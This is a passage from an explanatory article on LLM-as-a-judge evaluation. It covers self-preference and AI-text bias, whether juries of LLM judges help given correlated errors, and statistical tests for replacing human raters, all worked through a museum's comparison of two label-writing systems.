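That doesn't make self-preference negligible. Gemma-2-9B's result counts as a 47% reduction, although a judge that doubles its error rate in its own favour is seriously biased. Negative differences also count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average. The difference in percentage points better measures how much a judge favours itself.

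The control also changes which models appear most biased. Chen and colleagues had measured a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, and concluded that larger models favour their own outputs less. Roytburg and colleagues reused those responses and found that the smallest model chose worse outputs about half the time regardless of which model wrote them, which looks like guessing. The 14B and 32B models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors favoured their own outputs.

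The control isn't perfect, because two outputs can lose to the same rival by very different margins. GPT-4's controls came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's. That could explain the large negative difference in the table. The size of an effect also depended on how the researchers chose the controls. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average difference on mathematics, coding and exam questions ranged from about 4 to 12 points.

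### Do current judges favour themselves?

Most of those models are from 2024 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer ones on 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst with the authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

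All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. In a second test with simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

These results also show that a simple win rate is a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the other judges ranked them.

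The eight effects aren't fully comparable, because a model has less room to favour its own answers if the other judges already rank them highly. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so it could rank them at most about one place higher. Its effect of 0.97 is close to that limit.

Guessing can affect this measure too. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so if Qwen 3.8 27B ranked at random, it would appear to favour its own answers by about 2.5 places. Random errors could therefore explain the small effects for the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest. They can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranked its own answers at about 1.4 when the other judges ranked them at 3.7, because guessing would have moved that rank towards 4.5.

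The doctors reviewing the answers hadn't finished, so no human verdicts are available yet. GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about its answers and the other seven wrong. A model may also judge answers by the same standards it used to write its own. That would still be a problem for the museum, which wants to know which label visitors find clearer, not which one fits the judge's standards.

Chae and colleagues tried to test self-preference without the influence of writing style. They gave ten models from 2025 and 2026 a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and each model picked 20 for a story, repeating the task 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each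 judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With all ten judges included and a statistical model that let each have its own bias, the average bias was still not significant, but the judges' biases varied by roughly half a point, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. The average suggests that self-preference depends largely on wording, since these selections contained no text by the models. This fits the familiarity explanation, although Chae and colleagues see it as evidence against that explanation because each model had recognisable habits of selection.

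### Telling the judge who wrote what

Chae and colleagues then scored selections of similar quality again, labelling each as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. In a smaller test with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

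Ansari and colleagues found a slight effect in the other direction. On 200 questions, showing the judges the models' names reduced self-preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may not connect a product name with itself as readily as the words "your own", though the two experiments also differ in other ways. Most of the bias in the medical study appeared without names, so hiding authorship is sensible but does not eliminate self-preference.

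### Preference for a model's family

The medical study suggests that using a different model from the same company would do little to help the museum avoid self-preference. The study used eight models, two from each of four families. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked them.

Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the family effect. But the two published averages allow a rough estimate. Let o be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do, and s the same for the other model in its family. If both averages are plain means over the same answers,

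(o + s) / 2 = 1.27

o − s/7 = 1.22

The second equation subtracts s/7 because one of the seven other judges belongs to the family. Solving the two equations gives o = 1.4 and s = 1.2. Judges therefore favoured a sibling model's answers almost as much as their own, as we would expect if familiarity or shared standards matter more than recognising one's own text.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in models that accept images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model, the judge favoured the other model. By comparison, 12 fair coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

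### Preference for AI text over human text

A judge can also favour AI writing over human writing, whichever model produced it. This matters if the museum wants to know whether either system writes better labels than its curators.

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience writing AI papers compared literature reviews on topics they knew. The reviews came from nine AI systems and from human authors. The experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness, and the AI systems won only 23.0% of comparisons with human drafts, excluding ties. An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, assessed 500 of the comparisons and ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten.

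Self-preference can't explain this result. The judge was also one of the nine systems it ranked, but it put GPT-5.2 first and placed itself only one place higher among the AI systems than the experts did.

The judge and the experts disagreed mainly about the human drafts. The published ratings give a rank correlation of 0.64 for all ten sources (the paper reports 0.467) and 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone. A judge like this could help rank AI systems even if it is useless for comparing them with people.

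Better judges came closer to the experts. The paper's correlation was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these figures don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the human drafts.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a weaker version of the same preference in short stories. The study used 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five recent models. Llama-3.3-70B and 115 people scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who had written them.

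| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The human raters scored the AI stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and found no significant difference on the rest. The judge, Llama, scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is a preference for AI writing.

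Counting significant differences exaggerates the contrast between the judge and the people. For overall creativity, the gap between AI and human stories was about the same for the judge (0.10) as for the people (0.11), but only the judge's was significant, because the judge gave every AI story a 5. The judge's gap was larger than the people's on nine of the 11 qualities, including novelty, and might have been even larger if the scale hadn't stopped at 5.

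The human scores also have a weakness. Of the 115 people, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the study offered the human-written stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Many readers may therefore have read these stories in an AI's wording, which would hide differences in style.

Familiarity could also explain this preference. The judge gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text, even for originality and novelty. This makes it poorly suited to identifying the more original of two stories.

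### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family from the systems it compares. If A runs on a GPT model and B on a Gemini model, the museum could use Claude as the judge. This removes self-preference and most family preference, but not a preference for AI-written text.

Rewriting both outputs in the same style reduces the bias somewhat. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" style before the judges compared them. Llama-3.1-70B's bias fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, and the 8B model's fell from 18.7 to 7.2. Rewriting makes sense when the evaluator cares only about content, but the museum is comparing how well the labels are written, so rewriting them would remove much of what it wants to measure.

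*Activation steering* adds a fixed set of numbers to the judge's internal activations while it runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The best version reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for its own summaries, but also 47% of the deserved ones and 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5.

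Steering at those rates would do more harm than good in the earlier example of 100 comparisons. The unsteered judge is right in 78, correctly choosing its own output in 54 and the rival's in 24. Steering would correct about 16 errors but spoil about 37 correct verdicts. The judge would then be right in 56 to 62 comparisons, depending on how steering affected the six in which it had wrongly rejected its own output.

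In the same study, adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt reversed none of the undeserved votes. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason in writing first reduced self-preference for some models and tasks but increased it for others.

Another approach is to adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to do this in *UDA*, and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. This can correct a judge that overrates only its own work but, as the researchers acknowledge, it can also reinforce a preference that most of the judges share, such as one for AI text.

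Human votes can reveal a shared preference, but the museum's panel is too small to measure self-preference precisely. If the panel prefers B's label on 12 of the 30 objects and a judge related to A chooses A's on five of those 12, the undeserved rate is 42%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 72%, before the museum subtracts any control.

If the museum has to use a judge related to A, it can also run an unrelated judge on the same thousands of pairs. If A wins 70% with the first judge and 58% with the second, the gap can't come from the labels, because both judges saw the same ones. The museum can then ask the raters to vote on a random sample of the pairs where the judges disagree. When it compares a system's labels with a curator's, it should rely on the raters' votes unless it has checked the judge on that kind of pair.

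## Does adding more LLM judges help?

One judge's taste limits reliability no matter how many labels the judge compares, as Anand's ceiling showed. The museum could instead use a *jury*, in which several LLM judges vote on each pair and the majority decides.

The argument for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as voters are added. With independent errors, a majority vote of three judges who are each right on 70% of pairs would be right on 78%, and a vote of nine would be right on 90%.

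*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a jury of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The jury agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on all three datasets (κ of 0.763 against 0.627 on the first) and cost about a seventh as much. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking from public votes in Chatbot Arena.

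GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the factual questions, though. Telling it not to overthink raised its κ on the first dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. The jury's κ was only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on two datasets, and 0.006 lower on the third.

### The effective number of votes

Condorcet's argument fails if judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. Both will be wrong on 4% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on about 10% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

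For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the same correction as the design effect for human votes on one object. As the jury grows, the result approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.4, a jury of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

The formula shows how much averaging reduces random error, but not how often the majority is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) models that by letting the judges' chance of being right vary from pair to pair. On some pairs nearly all the judges are right or nearly all are wrong, so extra votes change little. The last column of the table applies this model to judges that are each right 70% of the time.

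| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.4 | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 84% | 73% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 90% | 74% |

A high effective number of votes doesn't mean the judges are good. Nine judges that answered at random would have independent errors and count as nine effective votes.

### Nine judges worth about two

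Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three main tasks tested language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations. Each inference item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common one as the right answer. The fourth task, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better, so it is the closest to the museum's task.

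| Task | r | Effective votes | Jury accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury was about as accurate as its best member on MNLI and less accurate on the other three tasks. Giving more accurate judges more weight changed the jury's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors on MNLI more alike, raising r to 0.456.

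Human votes were also correlated, but less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which by the formula means an r of about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours the people, because the answer key is their own majority vote. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake, the answer key counted it as correct, and any judge that avoided it was marked wrong.

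Using many more judges didn't help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* used the same three inference tasks and found that 32 judges had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. But the count depends on the goal. For reproducing how people's labels split, the jury's vote shares were about as accurate as those from two to four randomly chosen people.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

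*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a higher figure for ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts. On RewardBench, r was 0.21, which gives 3.51 effective votes. But the judges were weak, averaging only 63% accuracy on a subset of 400 pairs.

On the same 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 effective votes. At those rates, when one judge is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, only 1.3 percentage points above the average for a single judge.

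Mixing five open models with six stronger ones raised the effective number to 3.83, but the majority vote was 91.5% accurate, lower than that of the three strong models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed jury did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Mixing gave the highest accuracy only on this second dataset, which had just 300 pairs, although the paper's introduction reports the advantage without that qualification.

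Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little, because their errors are still correlated. In Kohli's study, the correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three LLM judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Most of these errors were on items where the human raters had also disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. No jury in the study was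 significantly more accurate than its best member.

### Several copies of one judge

Copies of one model make even more similar errors. Yang and colleagues ran the same model several times with random sampling and took the majority vote. On the LLMBar benchmark, the error correlation for four sizes of Qwen3 was between 0.94 and 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

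Their example is a jury of copies of Qwen3-1.7B, which was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of Condorcet's argument, because the judge was right less than half the time, and adding independent votes would then make the majority less accurate. The results for all their single-model juries are stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by 8 to 9 points, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors were typically wrong by less than one.

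### Why the object is the right unit of analysis

As with the human panel, treating correlated votes as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose nine judges compare A and B on 200 objects, and A gets 54% of the 1,800 votes. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 51.7% to 56.3%, a clear win for A. With a correlation of 0.5 between votes on the same object, the interval runs from about 49% to 59%, which includes a tie.

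The correlation that matters here is between the judges' votes, not their errors. Good judges often vote alike because one label is better. If two judges are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, and each system writes the better label half the time, the judges' votes still have a correlation of 0.64.

The museum can avoid estimating this correlation by treating each object as one observation. It calculates the share of judges who chose A for each object, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of objects to get the standard error. In this example, the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37/√200, or about 2.6 percentage points.

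Hossain and colleagues compared the two methods on samples of 100 pairs from RewardBench. In one category, pooling all the votes gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation did so in 52%. Only the pooled test was significant in 28% of samples. This happened in 22% of samples for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instructions, so wrongly pooling votes doesn't always change the conclusion.

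Even the correct interval accounts only for the choice of objects. If all nine judges favour A's style, the interval will centre on the wrong win rate. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was consistently stricter than the panel of medical experts, and averaging the three models' scores can't remove a tendency they share.

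### Why a mixed jury can still be useful

Kohli's comparison with the best judge relies on hindsight, because identifying it requires trusted labels. The best judge also changed with the task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and Yang and colleagues found three different best judges across four datasets.

The museum has only 30 labelled pairs, too few to identify the best judge reliably, so it should compare the jury with a typical judge instead. Kohli's jury did help by that standard, with 72.0% accuracy on MNLI. That is 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the accuracy to expect from a judge picked at random.

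A jury also reduces the effect of any one model's biases. Verga and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while public votes ranked it fourth. If one of three judges overstates A's win rate by 12 points and the other two are unbiased, their average is off by 4 points. The museum should report each judge's win rate as well as the average, so readers can see whether one judge differs from the others.

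One judge may also fail completely. For example, it may return a score of zero whenever a script can't read its reply, which is one of the faults *RoPoLL* (2026) considers. Taking the median instead of the average limits the effect. If five judges score a label 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0, the average is 6 but the median is 7. With pairwise votes, taking the majority gives similar protection as long as most of the judges work.

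More elaborate methods give some judges more weight. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by dividing the gap in strength between two outputs by a number σ specific to each judge. A judge with a small σ responds more strongly to differences in quality and so has more influence. The method needs no human labels to estimate σ, and it ranked outputs better than plain averaging on standard benchmarks. But it estimates σ from how well each judge's choices fit a common ranking, so a bias that most judges share could look like reliability.

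With enough human labels, a program can learn which judges are reliable on which texts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, did this for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, choosing a jury for each text from a pool of ten models. Their juries agreed with human ratings better than single judges or fixed juries did. In the two tasks where they varied the jury's size, five to eight judges worked best.

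The museum doesn't have enough labels for that, and three to five judges from different companies are a reasonable choice. In Kohli's MNLI results, the average jury of three had 1.69 effective votes and the average jury of five had 1.96, compared with 2.18 for all nine judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also found that accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points when the researchers replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different errors. They chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

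### What unanimity and disagreement mean

Unanimous verdicts are more likely to be right than split ones, but they are far from certain. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items. The museum can therefore use disagreement to find doubtful pairs, but its raters should also judge some unanimous ones, because a bias that all the judges share produces no disagreement.

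Unanimous verdicts can also be repeatable without being informative. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report by a company that sells such predictions, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash which of two web pages had won a real test with customers. In a new set of tests, the model's votes were unanimous on 33. An earlier run had covered 31 of these and reached the same verdict on every one. The unanimous verdicts were right 76% of the time, but always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 94% of the time. In a larger set of 330 tests, however, unanimous verdicts agreed with the outcomes better than the rest, so 33 tests are too few to dismiss them.

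People can share a mistaken belief too. Dooskin asked 15 experts to make the same kind of prediction. They agreed fairly well (κ = 0.53) but predicted the real outcomes no better than chance.

Judges that choose different winners may agree about the answers' qualities and only weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied pairs of answers on which 21 LLM judges were split. Two judges chose the same winner only 49.8% of the time, but they agreed on 84.3% of questions about particular qualities of the answers. They agreed less on some important qualities, though. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time but about whether the final answer was correct only 66.0% of the time.

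When its judges disagree, the museum can ask them about each quality separately. If they agree that A's label is livelier and B's is more detailed, the choice depends on what visitors prefer, so the raters should decide. If they disagree about whether a label contradicts the catalogue record, the curator should check.

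## When can an LLM judge replace human raters?

The museum can't use a fixed κ or agreement rate to decide whether its judge can replace raters, because the raters also disagree with the majority. In the earlier example with ten unanimous pairs and 20 split ones, the average rater matches the panel's majority on 80% of pairs and would fail a pass mark of 85%.

How often raters disagree with the majority also depends on the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested GPT-4o on ten datasets in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one dataset, crowd workers labeled the link between two words as one of 16 types, and two workers agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of items but still qualified as a replacement. On MT-bench, where two people agreed 66% of the time, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items and didn't qualify.

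### Leaving out one rater at a time

The *alternative annotator test* that Calderon and colleagues propose compares the judge with each rater in turn:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the left-out rater. The higher share wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge.
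3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the five raters vote B, B, B, A, A on a pair of labels, and the judge votes B.

| Rater left out | Remaining votes | Agree with the judge | Agree with the left-out rater | Result |
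|---|---|---|---|---|
| One who voted B | B, B, A, A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Tie |
| One who voted A | B, B, B, A | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Judge is better |

The judge ties with three raters and beats two. If it had voted A with the minority, it would have tied with all five, so a judge can side with the minority on a three-to-two split without losing to any rater. On a four-to-one split, it would lose to the four majority voters and tie with the fifth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicts the majority vote does at least as well as every rater on every item.

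The correction for multiple tests is the *Benjamini–Yekutieli* method, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg. It suits this test because the comparisons overlap, as each rater's votes also help to assess the other raters. With five raters, the judge beats all of them if every p-value is at most 0.022. If only one p-value is low, it has to be at most 0.0044 for the judge to beat that rater.

### How the cost allowance changes the verdict

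The allowance ε lets an evaluator accept an LLM judge that is slightly worse than a person, because its verdicts are much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They also advise a smaller value when agreement among the raters is low.

The table shows p-values for three invented judges. Each judge has the same results against all five raters, so it passes if its p-value is at most 0.022.

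| Pairs | Judge better | Rater better | Tied | p if ε = 0 | p if ε = 0.1 | p if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.014 | below 0.001 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

The first two judges are exactly as good as the raters. Without the allowance ε, they would almost never pass. With ε at 0.1, the judge passes on 100 pairs but not on 30. With ε at 0.2, even the third judge passes, although it loses to each rater three times as often as it wins.

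The choice of ε mattered as much. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The museum should choose ε before it sees any results. The suggested values make the test most lenient when the raters are experts, which is reasonable if the goal is to save money but less so in fields such as medicine, where a wrong verdict can do harm.

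### How many raters and items are enough?

The test needs at least three raters. With only two, excluding one leaves a single person for comparison, so the result shows only which of the two the judge resembles more. The t-test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100.

That range mainly suits an ε of 0.2. With an ε of 0.1, the judges that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items. The museum's visitors are closer to crowd workers than to experts, so the ε of 0.1 applies and its 30 objects are too few.

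A judge can fail the test because there is too little data, so failing doesn't show that it is worse than the raters. None of the six LLMs passed on MT-bench without worked examples in the prompt. But MT-bench had only about two raters per item, so leaving one out usually left just one. The LLMs also dated from 2024 or earlier.

### How a useless judge can pass

Because ties count for both sides, a judge can pass by always giving the most common answer. A majority of experts gave 89% of the SummEval news summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on consistency, although its scores for the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores.

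This matters for the museum's separate question of whether a label contradicts the catalogue record. Suppose 5 out of 100 labels contradict their records, and every rater spots all five. A judge that never flags anything ties with each rater on 95 labels and loses on five. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.012, so the judge passes despite catching none of the errors. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare majority labels, which would reveal this judge's failure.

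If only one curator can check the labels, the museum can use a variant of the test that treats the curator's verdicts as correct and compares how often the judge and the volunteers match them. This only shows whether the judge is better than the volunteers, so careless volunteers could make a poor judge look good.

### Replacing one label and recalculating α

Another approach, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), is to replace all of one rater's labels with the LLM's, recalculate Krippendorff's α, and repeat this for each rater. The method, called a *Statistical Turing Test*, is an equivalence test, so the LLM passes only if α neither falls nor rises by more than a set margin.

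The LLM passed the equivalence test on film ratings from MovieLens (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked political claims (p = 0.155). He et al. conclude that people and the LLM were distinguishable on PolitiFact, but a p-value of 0.155 shows only that the test couldn't establish equivalence.

Both tests require the same people to label many of the items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. It works even if every item has different raters, provided each item has at least three human labels. A script draws a random sample of the items with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and calculates α. It then replaces one of the three labels at random with the judge's and calculates α again. It repeats this several hundred times.

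The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, α falls by less than a margin:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − α_h)

Here α_h is the agreement among the human labels, and k is the number of labels drawn per item. Omar and colleagues calibrated the default c of 0.1 with three labels per item, so k_c is 3. When k is also 3, the judge may increase disagreement, 1 − α, by at most 10%. Drawing more labels shrinks this margin, because replacing one label out of five changes α less than replacing one out of three.

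If the museum's raters have an α of 0.30, the margin is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07, so the judge may lower α to 0.23. With three labels, the judge is in two of the three pairings, so if it chooses A about as often as the raters do, it can disagree with a rater up to 15% more often than two raters disagree with each other. Two raters with an α of 0.30 disagree on 35% of pairs, so the judge can disagree with a rater on up to about 40%.

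Because α corrects for chance, the judge that never flags a contradiction fails this test. The raters in that example agree perfectly, so the margin is zero, and replacing one of the three labels with the judge's lowers α from 1.00 to 0.48.

### How many items does AltRA-Test need?

Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 items. In simulations with four possible labels and 100 items, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed. Tasks with only two labels are harder, and even with 200 items, only 82% of the more accurate judges passed.

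The museum's raters choose between two labels, so 100 pairs may not be enough. By a rough calculation with three raters and an α of 0.30, a judge exactly as good as a rater would pass about one time in four on 100 pairs. It would need about 600 pairs for a 90% chance of passing. A judge that always picked the more popular label would nearly always pass on 100 pairs.

The raters also have to agree with each other to some extent, because if they label almost at random, a judge that labels at random can pass the test. In simulations, random judges never passed when human α was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only if human α is at least 0.2.

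That rule excludes many of the tasks where evaluators most want an LLM judge. Human α was 0.12 for preferences between generated images, 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices. If the museum finds an α this low, it could reword the question and collect new votes. If visitors like different labels, this kind of test can't show that a judge has captured a shared preference.

### How often do judges pass?

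Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, which asked for reasoning before the verdict, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%).

The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. The museum should choose its prompt using other pairs before it runs the test. The totals also include 39 combinations from five datasets with human α below 0.2, where a pass means little.

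The task made a large difference. Every judge passed the test on star ratings in restaurant reviews, but none passed it on the persuasiveness of arguments. The human raters' α for persuasiveness was 0.31, and replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered it to 0.06. The same replacement raised α from 0.28 to 0.33 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, whose task is closer to the museum's.

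One dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels to check the test against. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer and people usually know it, but not that it works for matters of taste.

The two tests often give different results. On datasets that suited both, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. Each test passed slightly under half of the judges, so they would agree about half the time by chance, and κ is only about 0.44. For irony detection, AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alternative annotator test passed none. The museum should choose one test in advance, because running both and reporting the more favorable result would make it too easy for a judge to pass.

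### Can a judge agree with people too well?

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 LLMs with three people who scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. They first dropped every judge whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. They then calculated each remaining judge's average κ with the three people and compared it with the people's average κ with each other, which was 0.801. They called the 23 judges within one standard deviation of the human average "human-like" and the four that were further above it "super-consistent".

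Han and colleagues ask whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties that people notice. These results can't show which, because the groups barely differ. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. One super-consistent judge had a κ of 0.804, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counted as human-like.

A judge can exceed the human agreement rate just by always picking the more popular answer, as the GDPval example showed, so high agreement isn't suspicious in itself. Such a judge would fail the equivalence test from He and colleagues but pass the other two tests. The other two suit the museum better because it wants to choose the better system. An equivalence test makes more sense when the judge has to reproduce the variety of people's opinions.

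### What a pass does not cover

Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors that people and the LLM share. If the raters are swayed by confident wording, for example, a judge with the same weakness will agree with them and can pass. A judge that avoids the raters' mistakes may even be less likely to pass. In their simulations, better judges passed 100% of the time when people and the judge shared a bias, but 91% of the time when only the people had it.

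Passing the test also doesn't show that a judge reflects a minority's views. Omar and colleagues examined this with DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four LLMs passed when everyone's ratings were pooled. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters, but with 13 tests, even a good judge could fail one by chance. The results justify collecting more ratings from Latinx raters, but they aren't strong evidence that the judges misrepresent that group.

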